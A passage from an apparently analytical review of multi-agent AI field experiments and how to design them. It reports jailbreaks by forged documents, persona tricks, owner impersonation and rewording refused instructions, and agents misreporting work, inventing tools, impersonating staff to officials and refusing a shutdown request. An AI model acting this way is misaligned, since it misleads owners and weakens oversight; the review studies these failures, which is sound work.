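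Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Team members tested the complete program less often than the single agent and were less likely to fix harm when they found it. The single agent's average advantage across models was 24 points, but it fell to 4 after controlling for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. The AI annotator that identified these behaviors knew each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgments. In a more direct test, making one coder responsible for overall safety and giving everyone a written safety specification usually brought teams back to about the single agent's level, which supports the explanation. The evidence is weaker for the news task, where the three behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap only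 with Opus 4.7.

All these teams consisted of copies of one Claude model, so the experiment compares same-model teams with single agents and can't show what mixing models adds. *Worse Together* has the same limitation. In its shared-budget setting, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents reached 30% of the best achievable value, while a single Opus 5 agent serving everyone reached 64%. Sonnet 5 teams reached 12%, against 32% for the single agent. Paliskara and colleagues tested models from three developers but report the results one model at a time. An obvious next experiment would put Opus 5 agents, which never interfered with their peers' jobs, on a team with GPT agents, which often did.

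### Whose behavior was it?

Events in a mixed group are hard to attribute to one model. o3 invented the contact list, but Sonnet created the file and all four agents kept up the search. When Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, joined the Village near the end of the 2026 fundraiser, AI Village reported that it seemed to pick up every bad habit in the group, including spamming message boards for agents and then just waiting. Kimi might have done the same on its own. In Agents of Chaos, agents also passed unsafe practices to one another, so an agent's behavior may come from something it read. Researchers can tell from a log who acted first, but not whether the others would have acted without that example.

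Removing disruptive agents reduces the amount of surprising behavior an experiment can find, because disruption is one of the things it is meant to find. The Village retired o3 after it had spread false information for months, and Binksmith says the staff have occasionally retired other consistently disruptive agents. This makes sense for the Village, which is also meant to show what its other agents can do. In a group of eleven, however, removing one agent also eliminates 10 of the 55 pairs. The remaining agents may then look more reliable than they would alongside a disruptive one, and someone comparing early and late Village agents could mistake the effect of removing o3 for progress in the models.

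There is still a good case for removing an agent that keeps causing the same problem. Researchers learn little from another imaginary spreadsheet, and it may prevent the other agents from doing anything new. A reasonable compromise is to move the agent to a smaller group instead of retiring it, and to record when and why. Researchers can then report results from before and after the change. The Village keeps retired agents' memories and can bring the agents back, so it could also test whether newer models would still believe o3.

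### Mixed groups, copies and single agents

To learn what mixing adds, researchers can run the mixed group, each model alone, and groups of copies of each model. If o3 invents contact lists when it works alone, the habit doesn't depend on other agents. If the lists appear only in groups, including groups of o3 copies, the habit depends on interaction but doesn't require different models. If a long search happens only when o3 works with Claude agents, the combination probably causes it. The groups should have the same size, goal and tools, and every agent should start with a fresh memory.

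With *k* models, this takes 2*k* + 1 conditions. Four models need nine conditions, so five runs of each would cost $45,000 at $1,000 a run. A behavior that occurs in 20% of solo runs would still have a 33% chance of not appearing in five runs, and researchers might wrongly conclude that it occurs only in groups. With the Village's 27 models, the full design would have 55 conditions, so it is practical only for a few models at a time.

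El Kandoussi came closest to this design, although only one model had a group of copies. All 208 runs cost about $300 because the agents only talked and didn't operate computers. Researchers could follow the same order, first running a large mixed group once to find an odd event, then testing that event with short, cheap runs of only the models involved. For the contact list, they could give fresh groups one false claim about a missing file, vary which model makes the claim and which models receive it, and measure how long each group keeps searching.

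## Letting in strangers and adversaries

People add variety to an experiment because they watch what an agent does and adjust. In Agents of Chaos, several researchers tried and failed to pass as an agent's owner. One of them tried again in a new private conversation, where the agent could not see the failed attempt, and this time the agent obeyed orders to delete its own memory and instruction files. A fixed set of tests would probably have stopped at the first refusal. Visitors also try things that few designers would think of, such as telling a vending agent that it is a Soviet machine from 1962.

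### Four kinds of visitor

Curious visitors want to see how an agent reacts, helpful ones want it to succeed, and mischievous ones want to amuse themselves. Hostile visitors want to control the agent, take something from its owner or do damage.

The AI Village attracted at least the first three kinds in its first season, when anyone could post in the chat. AI Village's *Season 1 Recap* describes a viewer who asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether it wanted an upgrade. Claude declined and promised to do better. A more helpful viewer told Claude 3.7 Sonnet that it had made up the email address it was trying to send a thank-you note to. Other visitors inspired the agents to attempt an OnlyFans page, and the staff had to start moderating the chat earlier than planned. Many people wanted the agents to help them with tasks such as planning a trip to Warsaw or to tutor them in math in Spanish.

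It can be hard to tell a visitor's intent from their messages. In June 2025, a user urged the Village's agents to adopt an esoteric productivity framework. According to AI Digest's Claude-written summary, the agents narrowly avoided getting "jailbroken" (tricked into dropping their restrictions), but the user may have been joking or sincere. Researchers who want to compare kinds of visitor should therefore assign visitors roles or ask them beforehand what they plan to try.

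### Twenty researchers and six agents

Agents of Chaos relied on visitors who were allowed to be hostile. Shapira and colleagues put the four Kimi agents on one private Discord server and the two Claude agents on another. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled it, and everyone else counted as a non-owner. The agents' first job was to find lab members' email addresses and send greetings. The team then invited the whole lab and interested collaborators to look for weaknesses. The twenty researchers who took part mostly used Discord and email, and people initiated most of what the agents did.

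The abstract mentions eleven case studies, while the online report lists sixteen. The first eleven are the main cases, and the other five are attempts that did not turn out as the researchers had expected, mostly because the agents resisted. Not all of the main cases are failures, since in one an agent taught another to download research papers. A timeline in the online report classifies eight of the sixteen cases as harmful, four as about the agents' community and four as defensive.

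These counts don't give a success rate for attacks, because the team did not document every failed attempt. They also don't show which model was safer. Ash, one of the Kimi agents, appears in at least seven of the eleven main cases, but the visitors chose which agents to approach and may have kept returning to one that had already given in.

### Secrets, false reports and lucky refusals

The first case was meant to test whether Ash would reveal a visitor's secret to its owner, Chris, but it led to events the researchers hadn't planned. Ash reset its email account to protect the secret, then reported that the secret was gone. But the reset had only deleted the email setup on Ash's own machine, and Chris could still see the message on the email provider's website. The next day Chris asked for a summary of events, and Ash posted its version on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Another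 agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for credential theft.

In another case, an agent named Jarvis had a fictional owner with a made-up Social Security number. Jarvis refused when a visitor asked directly for the number. But when the visitor asked for the whole email that contained it, Jarvis handed the email over with the number, bank account and medical details still in it. A tester who asked only the direct question would have concluded that Jarvis protected private data.

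Ash also helped a researcher write a "constitution" for the Discord server, which the researcher could edit later. The researcher added harmful instructions to it, and Ash initially refused about half the time. The researcher then reworded the instructions, sometimes using what Ash had said when refusing, until Ash complied in every case. Ash removed people from the server and tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also shared the document with another agent without being asked.

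The two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, rejected an attack, but for a poor reason. A researcher emailed them claiming to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Neither agent believed the email. They checked by messaging Andy's Discord account and took the reply, that it was still Andy, as proof, although an impostor would have said the same thing. The agents then congratulated each other, even though both had relied on the same account.

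Shapira and colleagues call this circular verification. Their criticism of the check is right, but the agents were still sensible to refuse the email, since it came from an unfamiliar address and asked them to ignore their usual contact. Their mistake was to treat the Discord reply as conclusive, which a score based only on the outcome would not have revealed.

One of the more interesting events was not a planned test. A researcher, Natalie, had separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When Andy reminded them to deal with their email, they posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, and Doug warned Mira that Natalie was probing both of them. Mira announced that it would stop complying with such requests, but the researchers found no record of the new policy in its memory, so the change may not have lasted. The exchange gave the team an idea for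 another test, in which Ash also passed on a false warning about a person.

### What one counterexample establishes

Shapira and colleagues argue that one counterexample is enough to show that a failure can happen, so a single case shows that Jarvis could disclose a Social Security number. But a persistent group of visitors can bring out even a very rare failure, so one case doesn't show how common the failure is.

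If an attack works 2% of the time, visitors who make 100 independent attempts have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. With an attack that works half the time, they would almost certainly succeed. A report would present either success as one case study, even though the second attack is 25 times as likely to work on any given attempt. Visitors who learn from each refusal can do even better than this calculation suggests.

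Whether the frequency of a failure matters depends on who will use the agent. An attacker can keep trying, so the owner of an agent with access to private email should worry about an attack that works 2% of the time. Someone who wants to predict how the agent will treat ordinary colleagues needs the failure rate in normal use, which a study that encouraged people to break the agents can't measure.

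Refusals are even less conclusive. In one of the five extra cases, an agent rejected more than 14 variations of an attack that used fake system commands and role-play. By the exact version of the rule of three, 14 refusals in a row are still compatible with an attack success rate of up to 19% per attempt. Shapira and colleagues also consider refusals inconclusive, and give the example of the impersonation of Ash's owner, which failed for several people before it worked.

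### Was the setup fair?

Shapira and colleagues concede that OpenClaw was not meant for several users, and the framework's own security documentation supports this objection. According to the documentation, OpenClaw is meant to have one trusted operator for each gateway, the program that connects agents to chat services and tools. The framework does not provide a security boundary between hostile users who share an agent. If several people can message an agent that has tools, each of them can steer the agent in everything it has permission to do.

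This warning became more prominent around the time of the study. On February 21, 2026, two days before the paper's date, OpenClaw (2026) called sharing a gateway among operators who don't trust each other "not a recommended setup". By February 26, OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) opened with a warning that the framework was designed for a single user. The timing doesn't show that the paper prompted the change. A later version of the documentation describes roles for teammates but says these don't isolate users from each other. It advises anyone hosting several organizations to give each its own gateway.

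The objection does limit what the study shows. Ash obeys strangers partly because Shapira and colleagues let them directly contact an agent with an unrestricted command line. OpenClaw's makers say they usually don't act on such reports unless someone shows that an attack got past an access control. By that standard, several of the eleven cases are misuse of a framework that worked as designed.

People do share agents. OpenClaw's documentation has a section on the risks of letting everyone in a Slack workspace message the same agent, which suggests that some users do this. Edge Esmeralda (2026), a month-long gathering in California, planned to give each of its more than 500 attendees an OpenClaw agent and let the agents talk to each other in a shared space. Giving everyone their own agent is closer to the recommended setup, but those agents would still receive messages from people their owners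 may not trust.

OpenClaw also accepts sharing an agent within a company team if everyone trusts each other and the agent handles only business. The twenty researchers mostly came from one lab, and they still set out to break the agents. They had been invited to, but colleagues may try to break an agent with little encouragement, as two newsrooms soon found.

### Two newsrooms and a vending agent

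In November 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs set up a vending agent at The Wall Street Journal for three weeks. The agent was a version of Claudius, the shopkeeper from Project Vend. Anthropic employees had already talked Claudius into giving them discounts and free tungsten cubes. The Journal's machine was a cabinet and a fridge with no sensors or locks. The reporter Joanna Stern, whose account To Vima carried in full, had to stock it by hand, and Claudius dealt with customers through Slack.

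The first version, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, followed its rules while only a handful of people could talk to it. The newsroom then let in nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine in a Moscow basement. Claudius then declared everything free for a day. Another journalist got it to stop charging altogether by citing a made-up company rule. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

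After a week, the partners switched to a version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported to an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash. This version refused discounts and special requests for a while. Long then produced forged documents in which a board of directors had suspended Cash's authority and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Cash, who accepted it after some discussion, and everything became free again.

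The second version had a newer model and a supervisor, but it also faced a harder test because the journalists had spent a week learning what worked on the first one. Its failure therefore doesn't show that the changes hardly helped. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may also have lost track of its goals as instructions and conversations filled its context window. Researchers could check this by showing the same forged documents to several fresh copies and several copies with the full history. If the fresh copies also gave in, the long history would not be necessary to explain the failure.

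Anthropic's Logan Graham added that the model in the trial had fewer guardrails than the ones customers use, so the results may exaggerate how easily a commercial version would give in. Stern saw the trial as a disaster, while Graham saw it as a list of things to fix. The AI Incident Database's *Andon Labs* page lists it as an incident involving reported financial losses. All three views are consistent with the trial being a cheap way to find weaknesses.

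In 2026, Andon Labs let another newsroom test an agent. About 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tried out Vendo, whose task was to buy supplies for people attending a conference (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Vendo refused to buy firearms or marijuana. One editor used Claude to forge a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior staff, but Vendo rejected the letter too.

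This looks like progress since the Journal's trial with the forged board documents, but the two trials differed in task, visitors and length. Vendo's main failure came from ordinary demand, not deception. Faced with dozens of requests at once, it lost track of orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference. Researchers who recruit only attackers could miss this kind of failure.

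Vendo also refused when a staff member asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a person. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs suggested, with a smile, that it might have a self-preservation instinct. One refusal is weak evidence for that, especially since the staff member was a customer, and a business agent that any customer could shut down would be badly designed. A better test would have someone with clear authority make the same request.

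### Opening and closing the Village's chat

The AI Village at first let viewers chat with its agents. Binksmith explains that the earliest agents were so bad at using computers and deciding what to do that they needed viewers' help to make progress. But some viewers misled them. During the 2025 merchandise contest, the agents fell for an elaborate hoax about a surge in squirrel stocks. The staff closed the chat in August 2025, once newer agents could work by themselves.

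*The AI Village*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with Binksmith, mentions that the agents kept track of which visiting humans were trustworthy. This behavior couldn't have appeared in a closed chat, where the agents had no strangers to judge.

The agents still behaved in surprising ways after the chat was closed. During the 2026 fundraiser, AI Village found that the agents aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents, on websites built for them. A Claude Opus agent joined a small blogging platform and wrote 187,270 of the platform's 187,460 comments. In an open chat, viewers would probably have remarked on this, and one might have told the agent to stop. An open chat can therefore keep researchers from seeing some behaviors while bringing out others.

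Even with the chat closed, outsiders can still influence the agents, because the agents browse the web and have email addresses. People and other agents sometimes email them suggestions. The agents often ignore these messages, but they can reply without the staff's approval. A designer who wants a period without visitors should also hold back incoming email, or at least record it.

For its event-planning goal in June 2026, the Village tried something in between by having one experienced organizer, Larissa Schiavo, join the #best agents' room. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* recounts that Schiavo offered the agents two venues, they unanimously chose one, and Schiavo signed the rental agreement. With a single known helper, readers can see that Schiavo found the venues and the agents only picked between them, which would be much harder to establish if dozens of anonymous viewers had been making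 suggestions. But one helpful expert brings much less variety than a crowd.

### When the visitor writes the surprise

A visitor may have caused a surprising behavior that seems to come from the agents alone. During Agents of Chaos, two agents seemed stuck in an endless conversation, and their owner panicked and took one down. It later turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep them going.

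The team then tried to create such a loop by telling Ash and another agent, Flux, to keep answering each other. In their original paper, Shapira and colleagues reported that the conversation lasted at least nine days and that the owner intervened. In the revised online version, it lasted about an hour and the agents stopped it themselves. The revised result is much less alarming, because the agents didn't need a person to end a pointless exchange. The team put its Discord logs online, so readers can check such details.

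When a visitor is involved, it helps to separate what the person supplied from what the agent added.

| Event | What people supplied | What the agents added |
|---|---|---|
| Ash's email reset | A secret, pressure to delete an email, and approval of the reset | The idea of resetting the account, and the false report that the secret was gone |
| The constitution | The harmful instructions | Sharing the document with another agent |
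| The Journal's board takeover | The forged documents and the whole plot | Accepting them |
| Doug's warning to Mira | Similar requests to both agents, and a reminder to check email | Comparing the requests, the warning and the new policy |

The last column contains the better candidates for surprising behavior. Claudius's acceptance of the board documents shows that it was gullible, but the plot itself shows only that Long was inventive. Doug's warning is more informative about the agents because nobody had suggested it.

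To make this distinction, researchers need a record of every message from a visitor, including private messages and emails. Each entry should have the time, the channel and a permanent account number, since visitors can change their display names. The log should also include edits to any shared document that the agents read. Researchers who looked only at the Discord messages would see Ash removing people from the server but might not find the instructions that led to it.

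An experiment should start with a period without visitors, long enough to show what the agents do by themselves. Suppose a behavior occurs at random, once every five days on average, and visitors have no effect on it. Five days without visitors would still miss it 37% of the time, and fifteen days would miss it 5% of the time. Agents may also change as their memories grow, so it would be better to keep a second copy of the experiment running without visitors throughout. In Agents of Chaos, the agents might have done almost nothing during a quiet period, because they rarely started work unprompted. Knowing this would have helped show how much of their later behavior depended on people.

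Visitors should consent before they start. They need to know that they are talking to AI agents, that researchers will record and perhaps publish their messages, and that the agents might repeat what they say. Ash published a post that named six researchers in the lab without asking them. One of them complained and then used the complaint to test Ash. The researcher demanded bigger and bigger concessions until Ash agreed to leave the server, and Chris had to tell it that it could stay.

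People who agree to attack an agent also haven't necessarily agreed to be part of someone else's attack. After the main two weeks, Natalie posed as Chris and had Ash send an urgent false warning about a dangerous person to everyone on its mailing list. Several participants wrote to ask what was going on. A consent form should warn people that this could happen and explain how to check whether a message is part of a test. It should also ask them to use invented secrets, as the team did with Ash's password and Jarvis's owner, because an agent may disclose whatever they tell it.

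## Real money, real customers and real platforms

An experiment in a real setting brings in customers, suppliers and officials, along with their money and rules. Unlike visitors who come to see what the agents do, these people have business of their own, and they can push an agent into situations that its designers never planned.

### What a simulator leaves out

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm and put an agent called Mona in charge. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, one customer wanted to give away free coffee, and Mona sold him 300 redeemable codes for $952. A simulated customer could have made the same request only if a programmer had written it or another model had generated it.

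A simulator's author may also leave out physical details. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. A simulated café might have tracked only how many eggs it had and what they cost.

In a real business, mistakes also have lasting consequences. Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to place expensive emergency orders with a grocery delivery service. One delivery came at 5 a.m., so a barista had to come in on his day off.

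In real deployments, agents also face rules set by other people. Mona had to email the city's alcohol licensing department, and it signed the emails with an Andon Labs employee's name because it reasoned that officials would answer a human faster. After someone told it to stop, it used another employee's name. If the department had been simulated and replied instantly, Mona would have had less reason to pose as a human.

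### Whose money is at stake

An experiment can put people's money at risk without giving the agent anything to lose. If the café fails, Andon Labs loses its investment, but Mona may lose nothing. Money reaches a language model as a number in its prompt, and a real balance looks the same as an invented one. Real money can still affect an agent if the agent believes the money is real and acts on that belief. People may also treat the agent differently because the money is theirs, which can happen even if the agent thinks everything is simulated.

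Experimenters can also threaten the agent itself. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a vending agent running on GPT-5 that claimed to have a tool for filling an Amazon shopping cart. When a staff member asked about the tool, the agent made up a name and a list of inputs for it. The staff member accused it of lying and warned that the company might replace its model or shut it down. The agent offered to stop using the tool but never admitted that the tool didn't exist. One exchange can't show that threats have no effect, especially since the agent may not have believed the threat.

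### Project Vend's first month

In the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs told Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, that it owned a vending machine. Claudius had to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. It had a starting balance and would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. In the prompt, they also gave the machine's capacity and explained that Andon Labs would do physical work for an hourly fee.

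The setup was partly real and partly staged. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Claudius could search the real web, set prices, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack. Nobody told it that Andon Labs was playing the wholesaler. The staged email tool kept Claudius from emailing real companies, but it also meant Claudius never had to bargain with a supplier trying to make a profit.

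Claudius did some of the work well. It quickly found two sellers of Dutch products when an employee asked for a brand of chocolate milk, and it refused to give instructions for making harmful substances. But the business lost money. An employee offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15 a six-pack, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero even after a customer pointed out that employees could get the same drink free from the fridge next to it.

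Claudius also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When one of them pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

The steepest loss came from tungsten cubes. An employee asked for one as a joke, and others did the same. Few people designing a simulated snack shop would have thought to include tungsten cubes. Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs, bought a lot of cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests.

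The episode in which Claudius claimed to be human began on March 31, 2025, when it made up a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs. When an Andon Labs employee told it that Sarah did not exist, it threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the cartoon family's address in *The Simpsons*.

The next morning, Claudius promised to wear a blazer and tie while delivering goods. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It eventually identified the date as April Fools' Day. Its notes then described an imaginary meeting in which security said that someone had, as a joke, modified it to believe it was human. After giving employees this explanation, it went back to normal.

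The real shop may not have had much to do with this. Anthropic points out that Claudius had discovered some of the staging. Its instructions said it was using email, for example, when it was using Slack. The deception may have contributed, and a long simulation might have produced a similar episode. The tungsten losses depended much more on real customers with a sense of humor.

### Seven machines, a shop and a café

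By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. More than 500 people had used them, and sales came to over $14,000. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from the staff.

One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a happy hour at which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold $50 store credits for $1 each. A customer ordered 1,000 of these and paid for them with $1,000 of the new credit. The agent later estimated that the goods it had sold would cost about $493,000, against revenue of $40. It asked Andon Labs for advice and eventually canceled orders. Most of this loss was never realized, because a person still had to approve every purchase.

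Andon Labs handled refunds manually, and its team's slow response to customers' requests led to stranger behavior. The agent acting as chief executive wrote page after page about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and created many pointless tasks. This crisis might never have started in a simulation where help always came at once.

Andon Labs then gave its agents whole businesses to run. It signed a three-year lease for Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco in April 2026. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Andon Labs told an agent called Luna to create a store for less than $100,000 and to turn a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had a company credit card. Blooloop's *Andon Market* adds that Luna had a phone, email, internet access and cameras, and that it advertised jobs and interviewed applicants by phone. Luna had the store ready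 for opening day but forgot to schedule any staff.

It is hard to tell how much Luna decides alone. After a commenter asked for logs separating human decisions from AI ones, Andon Market posted *On Running a Real Business* on its website, a reply in Luna's voice. It says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. But Moneywise reports that Andon Labs still approves significant purchases. An agent's description of its own work is also weak evidence, since earlier Andon Labs agents had described tools and colleagues that did not exist.

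The store's most publicized event, the firing of an employee, also depended on people. Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* quotes Andon Labs as saying it knew of no earlier case of an AI boss firing a human. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* explains that Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it while the employee kept coming in late. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. People then reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna's leniency was more surprising than the firing. It had spent months giving warnings and arranging training, and Andon Labs' cofounder Lukas Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

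Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini, also had broad control of its café. It turned the lease into a list of tasks, hired two baristas and managed them on Slack. A startup paid it $317 to name a pastry after the company for three months. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account that Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches because fresh ones kept spoiling. The baristas displayed its odder purchases, including 6,000 napkins, on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

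The café took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks, which hardly justifies PYMNTS's headline about booming business. An Associated Press story in Daily Sabah reported more than $5,700 in sales, but less than $5,000 left from a budget of over $21,000. In June, Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) put the balance at 18,486 kronor (about $2,000), down from 300,000 (about $32,000). The two reports disagree about the starting sum. Much of the money went on one-time setup costs, so the balance alone doesn't show whether the café loses money day to day.

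Andon Labs calls the café a controlled environment for finding failures. The company limits the harm to staff by formally employing them and, at least in the San Francisco store, guaranteeing their pay, according to Fortune (2026). But the café has no control group, such as a similar café run by a first-time human manager, so we can't tell which of Mona's mistakes are typical of AI agents and which of beginners.

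### The App Store trial

In CRUX's first trial, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 take an app through Apple's real review process. In about 45 minutes, the agent built a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The trial cost roughly $1,000, of which development and submission accounted for $25.

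The long wait for Apple's review gave the agent a chance to save money, and it cut its running costs from $35 an hour to $3 without being asked. At $35 an hour, ten days of waiting would have cost $8,400. A simulated review with an instant verdict would have left almost nothing to save. The researchers had made the wait more expensive by waking the agent every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual 30, so the behavior depended on their settings as well as on the length of Apple's review.

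Apple did not notice an invented phone number, which came from a range reserved for fiction. It also approved an app whose sound switch did nothing and whose store screenshot had formatting errors. Approval from a real institution is therefore weak evidence that an agent has behaved well.

Real institutions also don't always create the situations researchers want to see. Apple raised no substantive objections, so Kapoor and colleagues never learned how the agent would respond to a rejection. They could have tested this with a simulated reviewer that rejected every app.

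### A real market with three parallel copies

Most of these businesses ran only once, with nothing to compare them to. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) combined real stakes with a comparison. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about which belongings they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. The agents then posted offers and bargained on Slack for a week without human intervention.

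Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, its leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the Opus runs was real, meaning people would exchange the goods. Participants didn't find out which one until they had answered a survey about all four.

In the real run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. On average, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more for the same item than a seller with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The same broken bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

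Anthropic was surprised that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. This is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference, because even if two-thirds of people really preferred the Opus results, a test on 28 of them would have only about a 38% chance of reaching significance. The fairness ratings are stronger evidence, averaging 4.05 for deals with Opus and 4.06 for deals with Haiku on a seven-point scale where 4 was perfectly fair.

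Other surprises depended on participants' real lives. One employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already had. Another employee told an agent to buy itself a gift for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. Two agents arranged for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, and the employees kept the appointment. During that negotiation, one of the agents claimed to have just moved house.

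The design was also fairly cheap. Trades between participants cancel out, so the $100 budgets cost Anthropic $6,900 in total, and the three extra runs added only the cost of running the models. All four runs used people's real possessions and wishes, and any of them might have been the real one, so participants had a reason to take all four seriously. Experimental economists use a similar method when they pay out only one of several rounds.

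### When an agent thinks reality is a test

Realistic settings are partly meant to reduce evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Kapoor and colleagues cite work by Anthropic, Apollo Research and OpenAI that found that several generations of models recognized tests. But a model can still mistake a real setting for a simulation, as Gemini 3 Pro did in the AI Village.

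Real situations can look fake to an agent, which can judge only by what it reads. Someone tried to trick or jailbreak each of Andon Labs' vending agents almost every day, often several times a day. Customers who keep asking for tungsten cubes and forging documents make a real shop look more like a test than many simulations do. Andon Labs accepts this loss of realism because the customers provide free safety testing, but it may move to less hostile places if models realize their situation is unusual.

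Kapoor and colleagues told their agent about the evaluation partly because they doubted they could hide it. A capable model may work it out anyway, and because CRUX publishes its trials, future agents may read about them. Telling the agent also let them explain that it could freely ask for help with obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. Otherwise, it might have avoided asking and done worse than it could.

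Choosing what to tell the agent is harder for researchers who want to observe its tendencies, since an agent that knows about a test may hide them. If they say nothing, the agent may still suspect a test, and they won't know when it did. Insisting that everything is real might make it more suspicious. A sensible default is to say nothing about evaluation, make no false claims about the setting, and then search the logs for signs of suspicion, although this will miss any suspicion the agent doesn't write down.

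None of these trials isolates the effect of realism on behavior. Project Vend grew out of Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, but the customers and tools changed along with the stakes. Project Deal's two Opus runs come closer, since only one was real, but the agents presumably had the same instructions in both, so any difference would show how much runs vary by chance. Researchers could adapt this design by telling agents in some runs that the deals are binding and agents in the other runs that the deals are hypothetical.

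Testing whether an agent behaves differently when it believes the stakes are real would take many runs. Suppose it deceives someone in 40% of runs when it believes they are real and in 20% when it believes they aren't. A standard test would need about 82 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about $164,000 at $1,000 a run. It makes more sense to run this test in a cheap simulation, where researchers can change what the agent believes without changing anything else.

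### When play money would do

The main drawback of real-world experiments is that they are hard to repeat. Ten stores like Andon Market would need ten leases and up to $1 million, and each would still have a different street, staff and customers. Kapoor and colleagues add that the internet changes too. An agent repeating their trial next year could find more information online, perhaps including their account of how the first agent did it.

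Play money is enough when a behavior depends only on what the agent reads. The claim about the Amazon tool arose in a short conversation, so researchers could put the same questions to a hundred fresh copies of the model without running a shop. Once a real trial has revealed a behavior, they can simulate the relevant details. To study Mona's impersonations without emailing real officials, they could simulate a licensing office that replies after an hour in some runs and after two weeks in others, and count how often the agent uses a human's name.

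A simulation is less useful for learning what people will ask for or what an institution will allow. Kapoor and colleagues could have simulated Apple's review process, but they would have had to decide themselves whether it accepted a fictional phone number.

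## Running for weeks or months with lasting memory

If a behavior has the same small chance of appearing in every hour, one 400-hour run is as likely to produce it as twenty shorter runs totaling 400 hours. A single long run has a different effect only when earlier events change what is likely to happen later. That can happen when an agent writes down an error and later reads it as fact, when it repeats a habit because its notes describe the habit, or when other agents build on what it wrote.

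More can also happen in the outside world during a long run. In June 2026, some of the Village's agents had their GitHub accounts banned, and the agents kept all their projects on GitHub.

### Notes from one session to the next

About every 40 actions, a Village agent adds notes to its memory file and then starts a new session with the file in its prompt. When the file gets too long, the agent has to rewrite it. Binksmith says staff encourage agents to keep as much as they can and don't allow drastically short rewrites, which could erase most of what an agent knows. The file carries over from one goal to the next indefinitely.

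Agents still forget things. Binksmith mentions agents that forget they have a Twitter account and never tweet again. An agent can ask a search tool about a range of dates, and another model reads the chat from that period and answers, but the agent first has to realize that it has forgotten something.

Rewriting a memory file also changes the notes that remain in it. Kozobarich finds that the agents' summaries tend to keep conclusions and lose the doubts attached to them. Suppose each rewrite keeps a conclusion with probability 0.99 but keeps its doubt with probability 0.9. After twenty rewrites, the conclusion has an 82% chance of still being in the file and the doubt has a 12% chance, so the agent will probably read a guess as a settled fact.

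The problem also occurs outside the Village. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026), which covers months of work with coding agents, concludes that memory failures matter more than reasoning failures over such periods. After compression, an agent still has its plan but not the reasons for it, and it proposes building things that already exist. The memory system can also fail without an error message while everyone still trusts it, so researchers running a long experiment should check it regularly.

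A note that was accurate when written can mislead an agent later. For example, a note that the terminal is broken becomes wrong once someone repairs it. For this reason, Orogat (2026) argues in *Is Agent Memory a Database?* that the correctness of long-term memory depends on how the whole store changes over time, and that checking individual records is not enough.

### How a rejection became an endorsement

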